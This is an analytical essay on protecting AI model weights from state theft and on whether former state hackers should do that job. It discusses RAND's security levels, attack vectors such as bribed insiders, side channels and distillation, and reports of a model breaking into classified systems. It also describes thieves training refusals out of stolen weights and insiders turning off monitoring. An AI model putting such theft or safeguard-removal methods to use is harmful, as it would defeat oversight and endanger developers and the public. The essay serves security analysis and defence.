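# Can people with offensive cyber experience protect AI model weights from theft?

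## What stealing model weights takes and how well AI companies are protected

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training, and a large model has many billions of them. They are stored in files in a data centre, and anyone who copies the files can run the model on other machines without the developer seeing. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the most capable models, keep their weights secret for this reason, and foreign governments have good reason to want them. One proposal for protecting the weights is to hire people who have broken into computer systems for a government. Critics say these people may still be loyal to that government, or that protecting weights requires different skills.

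### What a thief gets

The usual starting point is a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to national security work. RAND focused on weights rather than training data or program code because the weights are the product of everything spent on building a model. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that expense but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure it had before training. This is hard to keep secret because many engineers work with it, any of them could memorise it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

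Losing control of a model's safeguards is probably worse for the developer than losing money. A developer trains its model to refuse certain requests, and it also runs separate programs, called classifiers, that read the traffic and block what looks dangerous. After a theft, the classifiers stay on the developer's servers, and the thief can train the refusals away, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a conference talk. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who are working on the highest grade of protection for weights. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, so a thief who took the weights of Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 goes only to organisations that Anthropic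 invites.

The servers may also hold models that no customer has used. According to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic's staff heavily use an internal model that is noticeably better at many of the company's own tasks, and the company does not plan to release it.

How much a rival state gains from theft depends on how far behind its own models are. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, suggests in passing, without a test, that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, is already about as capable as Mythos 5. If so, China would gain little from stealing Mythos 5, though the comparison leaves out the unreleased models. Thiergart answers the same objection by arguing that when two countries are level, each has more to gain from sabotaging the other's models. An intruder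 who can reach the weights may be able to alter them as well as copy them. There are also capable states other than China.

A theft of weights also can't be undone. In April 2026 a few contractors at Anthropic's suppliers got hold of a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could do this because the contractors had access to the models but never had the weights. Once someone steals the weights, the company has no access to revoke. The thief can make more copies, and if one reaches the open internet, anyone can download it. By RAND's count, that had already happened by 2024 to at least one model that was among the best of its time, and arguably to two.

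### How a state would go about it

States steal data through offensive cyber operations, which means breaking into other parties' systems to spy, steal or disrupt. A former operator is someone who carried out such operations for a state and now works privately. The groups that do this work are often called advanced persistent threats (APTs). They are skilled, well-funded teams, usually backed by a state, that pursue one target for months or years. RAND notes that most of them go undiscovered for years.

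These groups stand out partly because of their supply of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know of and so has not fixed. A single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and an earlier RAND study found that one typically stays unknown to outsiders for about five years after someone first finds it. RAND argues that monitoring software and a modest number of backup defences may well stop an intruder who has two zero-days, but that an intruder with fifty can defeat those too. Some states may have that many. Chinese law, for example, obliges people who find a flaw to tell the state before they tell the maker.

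For the same reason, the price of an attack is a poor guide to whether a state will use it. A state that keeps a stock of attack tools has already paid for them, so using one again adds little expense, though it risks discovery. A company may therefore be wrong to assume that nobody would use a browser attack that costs half a million dollars to develop on a single target. States also have large budgets for cyber operations. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for them in 2020, and RAND cites estimates of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea.

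An attack usually combines several modest steps, none of which would be enough alone. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, is an example. The attackers began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years before, but the employee had not installed the update. The attackers used the flaw to install a program that recorded keystrokes, captured the employee's password, and used it to reach sensitive material at LastPass.

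An attacker may also be an insider threat, someone who uses legitimate access to do harm, whether by choice, for money or under pressure. Counterintelligence means finding and stopping foreign spies, including those who try to recruit staff. Companies can test themselves against both outsiders and insiders by hiring a red team to attack them and find out how their defences fail.

After getting in, a thief still has to copy the files out without permission, which security specialists call exfiltration. Here the defender has an advantage, because the files are large. RAND put the weights of a leading model at terabytes. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to leave over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the data centre lets out only ten megabits per second, the same theft takes eighteen and a half days, which gives staff more time to notice it. RAND's experts disagreed strongly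 about such limits. Some thought them very useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them useless against a real attacker and a serious nuisance for everyone else. The limits don't protect the company's research ideas, which are also worth stealing, because an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart says.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine categories. It included a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it in the real world or, failing that, if several experts said they knew of cases that are not public. It relaxed this rule for some newer methods, mostly specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented thought were likely to emerge.

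| Category | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | An attacker exploits a flaw in a program that the company has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An employee types a password into a fake login page |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | An attacker forges the digital token that proves a user has logged in |
| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 | A researcher leaves a second copy of the weights on a less guarded server |
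| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A customer puts huge numbers of questions to the model and trains a copy on the answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | An eavesdropper picks up signals that leak from a computer with no internet connection |
| Unauthorised physical access to systems | 7 | A visitor leaves behind a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of whatever it connects to |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | An attacker hides code in a software library that the company builds into its own programs |
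| Human intelligence | 5 | A foreign service bribes an engineer, or gets its own candidate hired as one |

Many of the 38 attack vectors do not involve hacking in the ordinary sense. The first four rows, which RAND treats as digital cybersecurity, contain 15 of them. Physical entry, suppliers and human intelligence together account for another 15. These include bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, access stolen through a vendor and, at the extreme, an armed break-in or a military takeover of the building. These counts do not show how often attackers use each method, and RAND gives no figures for that. RAND insists that strength in one category cannot make up for weakness in another, so a company could fix every flaw in its software and still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

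### Grades of attacker and grades of defence

RAND sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system reaches a security level when it can hold off attackers of the grade with the same number. RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, which lists the minimum a company would probably have to do to reach it.

| Grades | The attackers | Some of what RAND expects of the defence |
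|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | Login with a second factor; a record of who opened what |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; guards at the data centre |
| OC3, SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists | Several people must approve sensitive access; two independent layers of security |
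| OC4, SL4 | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| OC5, SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most | Weights on a completely isolated network, outside production use; nobody has unsupervised access; eight independent layers |

RAND defines SL3 as "a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions", where standard operations are those that the leading states can carry out more than 100 times a year. The wording for SL5 is a good deal weaker than "can likely thwart". RAND asks only that someone "could plausibly" claim an SL5 system would stop most of the operations that the most capable states care about most. The same agency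 may be the attacker at both OC4 and OC5, depending on how badly it wants the weights and how much of its best equipment and staff it will commit.

Moving from SL3 to SL4 takes different kinds of work as well as more of it. RAND found eight attack vectors that are probably out of reach for anyone at OC3 or below but open to states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals has had no reason to defend against them. At SL4, the company can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and may have to change how it sets up its data centres. SL4 is also the first level at which RAND asks for a security team that can find zero-days itself. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to get there.

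All of this rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including six government specialists in information security and fourteen senior staff of leading AI companies, and reduced their estimates to rough averages. The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The public record can't settle this, because the great majority of the top state operations known to many of the national security experts have, they told RAND, never come to light. RAND concludes that its list is more likely to understate the threat than overstate it. That seems right for the list, but it does less to show that the SL4 and SL5 benchmarks contain the right measures.

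### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. The rating came from two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has looked into security at both companies, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3 and that this was far below what is needed to defend against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser and one of the experts thanked in RAND's 2024 study, saw a mismatch between how the companies talk about risk and what they spend on security, and thinks the law should require more of them.

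Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precise grade. It is hard for an outsider to judge whether two people must approve every access to the weights, or whether an old copy survives on a forgotten server, so an outsider could grade the company too high or too low. The objection does not refute the larger claim, which Anthropic itself concedes.

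Anthropic's 186-page risk report, published in August 2026, includes an appendix on the security of its model weights. According to rud.is's summary of the appendix, Anthropic designed its current protections against cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. They explicitly exclude sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days. The appendix adds that no developer of leading models, including Anthropic, is currently secure against those attackers. Faisal reports that the company also called its security inadequate for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025, or more capable.

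The attackers that RAND says an SL3 system should stop include insiders, such as disgruntled employees. A company whose protections exclude more sophisticated insiders could therefore fall short of SL3 even if it defends well against criminals. This may be one reason for the words "just below", and it is directly relevant to any plan to hire people with a background in espionage.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort to tighten security, which Anthropic began in early April after deciding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences and that its Mythos models were good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. It cut the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold weights, and it set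 its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The August report lists ten controls, including bandwidth limits, approval by two people for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten in the public version without saying which six, so readers cannot tell how complete any one control is.

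These are real improvements, but they don't clearly add up to a higher security level. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally, from conversations with the companies, that most of the leading developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with a few perhaps doing some SL4 work and others well behind. If that was about right, the two best-known developers have moved up one level at most in a year and a half, while what they guard has become far more valuable. Attackers other than states can sometimes get in too. CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) that researchers from a small Indian firm had broken into OpenAI.

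Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. It rents and builds computing capacity from several providers whose security is uneven, and each new site is another place to attack. Models are also improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. As Anthropic checks its customers more closely and makes it harder to train a copy on its models' answers, both legitimate and questionable ways of getting a model's abilities become harder, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

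Governments know how to protect secrets from other governments, but Thiergart doubts that their methods will work for AI companies, because security clearances take too long and many of the industry's technical staff are foreign citizens whom it cannot replace. Splitting up information so that each person knows only a part would slow research too much, and few engineers would agree to live next to a data centre in the desert. Some of what SL5 requires will therefore have to be new, and its designers will face opponents whose best methods are secret. Former operators know some of those methods first-hand, but they learned them while working for a state, and 23 of the 38 vectors lie outside the four categories of conventional digital intrusion.

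## The case for giving the job to people who have hacked for a state

The case for hiring former state hackers rests on four claims. The most capable attacks are secret, so anyone who relies on public knowledge will underestimate them. Much of an attacker's skill is judgement that comes only from doing the work. Defenders without that judgement protect the wrong things. AI companies have too few people with this judgement.

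Harris and Harris (2025) give the fullest statement of this view in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by their company, Gladstone AI, which works on AI and national security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and people who had run hacking campaigns for states. They concluded that somebody has to weigh security against the speed of research, and that the only way to do this well is to "put competent operators in charge". They use "operators" to include soldiers and spies as well as hackers.

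Others agree about the problem but look to the state itself to solve it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security, and OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking. In a 2024 essay, he predicted that once security agencies understood what was at stake, the government would consider locking down the AI companies or even nationalising them. This supports bringing in the agencies, but doesn't show that people who have left them could do the same job.

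### Attacks that never become public

The best support for the claim about secrecy comes from RAND's national security experts, many of whom said that most top state attacks never become public. Only a few people are the source for this, but they are in a position to know. RAND adds that even some senior security experts have never heard of certain tools that states use, or think they are impossible.

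RAND's interviewees gave similar estimates for ordinary digital break-ins, but their estimates for physical entry, suppliers and human spies varied a great deal. They also disagreed widely about large stocks of zero-days and about side-channel attacks, which read information from a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions. Someone who had used these methods for a state could presumably have told the others whether they work.

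Harris and Harris go further than RAND on side channels. They think it plausible that some states can already use them to take a model's weights directly, whereas the usual view is that such leaks are too slow for that, though they might reveal a decryption key. They blacked out their evidence in the public version and felt able to share only one, much weaker indication. They had watched a live attack work out the architecture of a small model from its hardware's power consumption. Claims about secret methods often come with the main evidence withheld, so readers must either trust the speaker or suspend judgement.

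Even if the secret methods exist, a former operator may not know the ones a likely thief would use. An American operator knows American methods, but American companies worry most about theft by China. The two countries' methods do overlap somewhat. RAND cites a case in which a Chinese group stole and used a zero-day belonging to the Equation Group, which researchers link to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

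In a January 2016 talk called *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, Rob Joyce, who ran the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, also cast doubt on how much secret methods matter. According to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), Joyce said that the NSA had very few zero-days, that states use them less than people think, and that persistence was an easier and less risky way into a big corporate network. He was often amazed to find openings as simple as administrators' passwords left inside scripts, networks with no internal divisions, and logged suspicious activity that nobody had noticed. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, said the talk was full of good information but found "nothing really surprising" in it.

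An NSA official has an interest in playing down how many secret flaws the agency can exploit. Still, Joyce and RAND can both be right, because Joyce was describing ordinary corporate networks, while RAND's higher security levels are for a target that has already closed the easy routes. A state has little reason to risk a secret method on a company that leaves passwords in scripts. Knowledge of secret methods is therefore more useful to a company with stronger defences. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, so the easy routes may still be their more urgent problem.

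### Skill that comes from practice

Joyce described an NSA operation in six stages. The team studies the target, gets in, makes sure it can stay in, installs its tools, moves through the network, and collects and copies out the data. Anyone can learn these stages, but it takes skill to choose among the many possible routes at each one and to know when to wait.

The SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, illustrates such choices. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, described it in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Investigators attribute it to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group began with companies that resell Microsoft products, because resellers often keep some access to their customers' systems. Once inside a customer's network, it used a flaw in Microsoft's login protocol to collect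 everyone's usernames and passwords. This is probably also how it reached SolarWinds, whose software helps other organisations manage their networks.

At SolarWinds, the attackers took over the system that assembles the finished program from the developers' files. It swapped in the attackers' files while the developers still saw their own clean code. The group tested its work on SolarWinds' servers for months before targeting any customer. Then 18,000 organisations installed the altered update, and the attackers picked more than 200 of them for further intrusion, including Microsoft and several US government departments. Once installed, the malicious program did nothing for about two weeks, then disguised its messages as normal SolarWinds traffic. A person controlled each intrusion manually. The group had access for about 14 months before anyone caught it.

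A defender could not have predicted this attack from a list of software flaws. The attackers succeeded by picking an indirect route, testing patiently and ignoring most of the organisations they could have entered. Harris and Harris report that every top operator they spoke to said nobody knows whether a capability is real until they have used it against an adversary. States give their hackers many chances to do this. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone. A private tester works with the target's permission and within agreed limits, and few clients would pay for 14 months of waiting.

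People can also learn this judgement by investigating attacks. FireEye, a private security company, noticed suspicious activity in its clients' networks and started the investigation. Once investigators knew what the intrusion looked like, they found it in one network after another. Staff who spent those months tracing the attackers' steps learned a good deal about how a state operation unfolds, without ever working as attackers. An engineer can also apply the lessons Nevo drew, which were to hold suppliers to the same security standard as the company itself and to use several layers of defence so that no single failure is enough for an attacker to succeed. But defenders can't study the method behind an operation that nobody has caught.

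### Where defenders look

Joyce told the audience that the NSA often knows a network better than the people who design and run it. Joyce attributed this to the time the NSA spends finding out what is really connected to the network. Owners may forget about devices that staff bring in without permission, or about heating and ventilation controllers. Joyce also urged companies to check their cloud providers, since they rely on those providers' security.

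Nevo gives a similar example, a USB cable that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Most companies with serious security forbid staff from plugging in stray memory sticks, but Nevo thinks even most security specialists don't know that a cable can also compromise a computer. The example shows that defenders have gaps in their knowledge, but not that only a state hacker can fill them, because the cable is an ordinary commercial product. Nevo had seen no report of anyone using one in a real attack.

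The most striking evidence for this claim comes from a data centre that Harris and Harris toured in November 2024 with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. The visitors asked questions such as who made the fire alarms and which company had built the data centre. One operator described an attack that could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The head of security thought the site would then be out of action for at least six months, and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris put the site's value at $2 billion, and say that every widely used assessment they know of had missed the threat. A few simple, cheap additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

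The finding was useful, but it came from soldiers rather than hackers, and it concerned sabotaging a data centre rather than stealing model weights. Harris and Harris argue that sabotage can lead to theft, because a company that loses its secure site in the middle of a race would have to move its work somewhere less secure. This is reasonable, though theft would follow only if several other things also went wrong. The visit also had no comparison group of experienced data-centre engineers who toured the same building and were asked how they would wreck it, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from the soldiers' experience of attacking such places.

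### What AI companies lack

One cyber operative told Harris and Harris that the AI companies had money, "but not for this", and "people who are smart, but not on this topic". A former Mossad operative told them that even readers of RAND's study who understand cybersecurity underestimate how hard SL5 would be to achieve. A former Israeli military specialist said nobody was trying to build a set of software secure from end to end.

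These speakers are anonymous, and their own careers give them reason to rate this kind of experience highly. None of them counted how many people with such experience the companies employ. The interviews are at least a year and a half old. The operative who complained about the companies' skills was talking about securing an entire computing cluster and its hardware suppliers, and thought the government might manage it as a "mega-project". Hiring a few people with that operative's background would not by itself provide trusted chips.

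Some of the evidence in the same report suggests that a lack of knowledge wasn't the problem. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws. One could have given users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. The other, which red-teamers had found and OpenAI had logged, would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. Together they made a complete route for theft. The researcher said that security staff and managers knew of both flaws and that nobody dealt with them for months.

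The report also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who guessed that the company's leaders understood the danger of foreign theft but did not care, because the government would do little to punish bad security and falling behind in the race would hurt them far more. The researcher stressed that this was a guess. But if it was even partly right, the company needed people with the authority to get flaws fixed at least as much as people who could find them.

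Joyce had seen the same thing elsewhere. NSA teams would test a network, report its weaknesses, and find the same ones when they came back two years later. They learned to start each return visit by trying the flaws they had already reported.

### What RAND would have a company hire

RAND's benchmarks are more exact about how much attack experience a company needs, because they specify staff as well as equipment. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

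| Level | Security team | Experience of state-backed groups on the team | Outside testers and helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | May be one person | None specified | None specified |
| SL2 | Qualified staff on call at all hours | None specified | An accredited firm tests the system |
| SL3 | At least two dozen people, or 5 percent of the company's headcount if that is more | At least one person | An elite red team with a record of finding and exploiting flaws |
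| SL4 | About 100 people or more, including top experts who can find important zero-days | At least ten people | A red team with a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services |
| SL5 | A dedicated group that searches for zero-days | At least ten people, as at SL4 | Probably help from the national security community |

At SL3, the one experienced person must have hands-on, real-world experience with APTs of the kind that capable states run, "either in offense or defense". A specialist who has spent years removing Chinese or Russian hacking groups from corporate networks would qualify, even with no offensive experience. The rest of the team should bring experience from several leading organisations.

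RAND wants the outside red team at SL3 to know how APTs work and to have employee credentials, the system's design and code, and a large budget. Its members will commonly have worked at organisations that focus on offensive security. RAND's two examples, the Microsoft Security Response Center and Google's Project Zero, both belong to technology companies. Project Zero's staff look for zero-days, so they have much of an attacker's technical skill, but they do not run spying operations.

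SL4 supports the advocates' case more strongly. RAND reasons that states have capabilities that other attackers lack, so the security team must have specific experience of dealing with states. The ten or more people with that experience must include both offensive and defensive backgrounds, although RAND does not say whether each person needs both. Most people with offensive experience at that level got it by working for a state or one of its contractors, so a company that follows the SL4 benchmark will find it hard to avoid hiring at least a few former operators. RAND asks that the outside red team have experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, which a former counterintelligence officer might provide just as well as a former spy.

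At SL5, RAND relies mainly on institutions. It suggests that national security agencies might advise on tamper-proof casings for the hardware that holds the weights and supply a short list of trusted hardware makers. Former staff can't replace an agency here, because they no longer see new intelligence and can't vouch for a supplier on the government's behalf. Most of Harris and Harris's recommendations also involve agencies. They want the NSA to work directly with every leading AI company, alongside private red teams, and they want intelligence agencies to help design the chips. Their main recommendation involving individuals is that data-centre builders should have current and former special operators test their designs for weaknesses to sabotage.

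RAND's requirements therefore support the claim that a company that wants to resist states needs some people who know from experience how states attack, and more of them at higher security levels, but not that these people are "best placed" to do the job. RAND's minimum at SL4 is about a tenth of the security team, and the benchmark doesn't require those people to be in charge. RAND does want the security team as a whole to have the power to overrule developers and managers, which would have helped with the two flaws at OpenAI. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a similar mixture. The task force's more than 50 participants include national security leaders, decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and engineers.

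### How long the knowledge lasts

Attack knowledge goes out of date. A zero-day loses most of its value once the maker fixes it, and former operators lose access to their old employer's tools and don't hear about new ones. Many of them also trained on office networks, which differ from the clusters that train AI models, and someone who left a spy agency ten years ago may never have worked with AI chips or training software. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that machine-learning systems are "shockingly insecure" even compared with other software. Hardly anyone audits the built-in code on AI chips, and some widely used training software comes with a warning that it isn't meant for secure environments.

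One reply is that defenders are slow too. Besides Joyce's story of the two-year-old flaws, RAND gives the example of SamSam, a program used to lock victims' files and demand money. Between 2015 and 2018, its makers attacked systems through flaws that had become public between 2010 and 2012, and they reportedly earned $5.9 million. The reply is true, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim about secrecy. If old, well-known flaws are still enough to get in, a company first needs people who install updates, and it can find them outside intelligence agencies.

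The better reply is that judgement lasts longer than tools. Joyce warned in 2016 that heating and ventilation systems could give an attacker a way in, and Nevo was still using the same example in 2024. Reconnaissance, the first of Joyce's six stages, means learning how an unfamiliar network really works, so a good operator should be able to learn a training cluster too. It is unclear how quickly this skill fades after someone stops attacking networks, so a company would be wise to test candidates before hiring them. It could ask a candidate to plan an attack on its own systems and see whether the plan contains anything its engineers had missed.

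### What a former operator may pass on

Secrecy is the harder limit, because American intelligence staff sign agreements that bind them for life, and British law places a similar duty on people who have worked for Britain's intelligence services. Former operators' most valuable knowledge is of methods that no defender has discovered, and they are least free to reveal those methods. This somewhat weakens the argument for hiring them, because its first claim is that the important methods are secret.

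Joyce's talk shows the value and limits of an insider's advice, since it was useful for defence but gave away very little about attack. Good Morning America quoted Joyce as promising to explain, "as a nation-state exploiter", what defenders could do to make an attacker's life hard. Joyce then recommended measures such as installing updates automatically, letting only approved programs run and restricting what each user can do. Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System* points out that Joyce said nothing about Quantum insert. Reporters already knew about this technique for injecting malicious code, which the NSA and its British counterpart had used to hack the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom.

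Former operators can do the same in private and in more detail. They can say that a particular weakness needs another safeguard without explaining who taught them to exploit it, and a red team can demonstrate the weakness by breaking in. On the data-centre tour, the head of security learned enough about the attack to estimate how long repairs would take, even though the visitors asked Harris and Harris not to publish the details. The operators in that case may have been drawing on their experience, which they are free to use, rather than on classified facts.

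Harris and Harris also propose that the government loosen the limit by briefing AI companies regularly on threats and finding a quick way to declassify information that would help them defend themselves. If that worked well, the companies would learn about some secret methods directly from the government and depend less on hints from former operators.

Until then, a former operator may give some of their best advice without explaining it. That matters little if the advice is to fit a cheap lock, but it matters a good deal if the advice is to redesign a data centre, or to leave one part of it alone because no attacker would bother with it. The company's engineers can't check the reasoning, so they have to decide whether to trust the person giving the advice.

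## The case that former state hackers have the wrong loyalties

Engineers who follow a former state hacker's unexplained advice are trusting the person's loyalty as well as their skill. Someone who decides how to protect model weights learns where every copy is, which alarms work and who can switch them off. If that person puts a government's wishes ahead of the company's, the government may learn all of this too.

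"Loyalty" covers several different risks. A former operator may have legal duties to an old agency, friends there, a wish to go back, or a secret assignment from it. Or they may have no lasting loyalty to anyone and work for whoever pays. A company would have to check for each of these risks differently.

### Five things "loyalty" can mean

Legal duties are the easiest to establish, because the former operator has signed a document. The lifelong duty of secrecy can be a problem even if the operator means the company no harm. If an intruder's tools turn up on the company's servers and the operator recognises them as the old agency's or an ally's, the operator may not be free to tell anyone. A company can ask candidates whether they have such a duty, and they can usually confirm it, but they can't say exactly what it covers.

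Former operators' friendships and shared outlook with old colleagues could do harm even if nobody breaks a rule on purpose. A former operator might mention an unreleased model to an old colleague over dinner, or grant an agency's request without asking for the paperwork that anyone else would have to provide. People who spent years worrying about China may also leave their own government off a list of likely attackers. Evidence of the problem would be a pattern in someone's work, such as leaving that government off the list, or government requests going through faster when that person handles them. Friendships alone don't show that someone has the wrong loyalties, and patriotism may make an American work harder to protect the weights from China.

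Someone who hopes to return to an agency has a reason not to annoy it. Reserve service creates a more direct conflict, because a reservist might spend the week fixing vulnerabilities in the company's network and the weekend in a military unit that looks for similar ones elsewhere. Unlike an old friend, an officer can give a reservist orders. Reserve membership is on record, but an employer learns that someone hopes to go back only if that person talks about it. American law forbids employers to reject applicants because they belong to the reserves, so a company that sees a conflict has to deal with it after hiring.

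Most people who hear this objection probably picture secret tasking, in which an agency asks its former employee to copy the weights, report on the company's research or leave a weakness for others to use. All of the weights could be stolen, because an employee who protects them may be able to turn off the monitoring that would have detected the theft. The signs would be access that the job doesn't require, gaps in the logs, or hidden contacts and payments. A trained operator knows all of these signs, so their absence is only weak evidence of innocence. But an agency that wanted a source inside an AI company would not need a former hacker. It could recruit a researcher, who would attract less attention than someone with an agency on their CV.

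A readiness to sell skills to the highest bidder is almost the opposite of the other four risks. Some former operators have sold their skills before, and one working for an AI company could sell details of its defences to a rival or a foreign government. The evidence would be past clients, debts and sudden wealth. Someone strongly attached to their old agency is probably less likely to sell secrets to its enemies, so a company that hires only people who have fallen out with their agencies may end up with more people willing to sell.

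### When a company and its government want different things

Former state hackers' ties to their home government matter because the government and the company can want different things. In 2026 the American government and the AI companies disagreed about who should have access to the models, what the companies should research and how the military could use the results.

In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the deputy director of the NSA, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a version inside a government system, or receiving a model for security tests on classified networks. If the agency uses the company's service, the weights stay where they are, but running a version on government machines may put another copy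 somewhere the company doesn't control.

The agency has a strong reason to ask. In June, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. No government agency has publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. An executive order issued the same month set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, and the order forbids any compulsory licence or approval.

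The government may be stricter in practice than the order. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but does not identify the models or the sources. If the account is right, the agency and the companies are already negotiating in private over what each will show the other. A security chief who passed news to friends at the NSA would weaken the company's bargaining position, even if no weights leaked.

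The dispute over cryptography concerned research rather than finished models. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, but Reuters reported that the labs had paused under pressure from the NSA.

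On 8 December the agency replied that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The statement is general and does not directly address the request for a pause. Both accounts could be true if officials see a pause in one sensitive field as protection against theft rather than as slowing technology down. *NSA backs AI firms in cryptography research row* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported that the NSA was also weighing new rules. These included requiring government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work with AI and giving the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking findings.

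That first look could be very valuable, because the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. A company that finds a weakness in common encryption normally wants its customers to change their systems before anyone exploits it, but a code-breaking agency might prefer to exploit it for a while first. In this case the NSA acted more like a protector, issuing guidance and warning the public sooner than the companies had expected. VandeHei reports that all three companies were pleased. Still, a former NSA employee inside a lab could give the agency a first look even if no rule required it, and the company would never know.

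### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The clash over military use is much better documented because it went to court. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

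Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them three days to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he said that if they refused, the department would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. President Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

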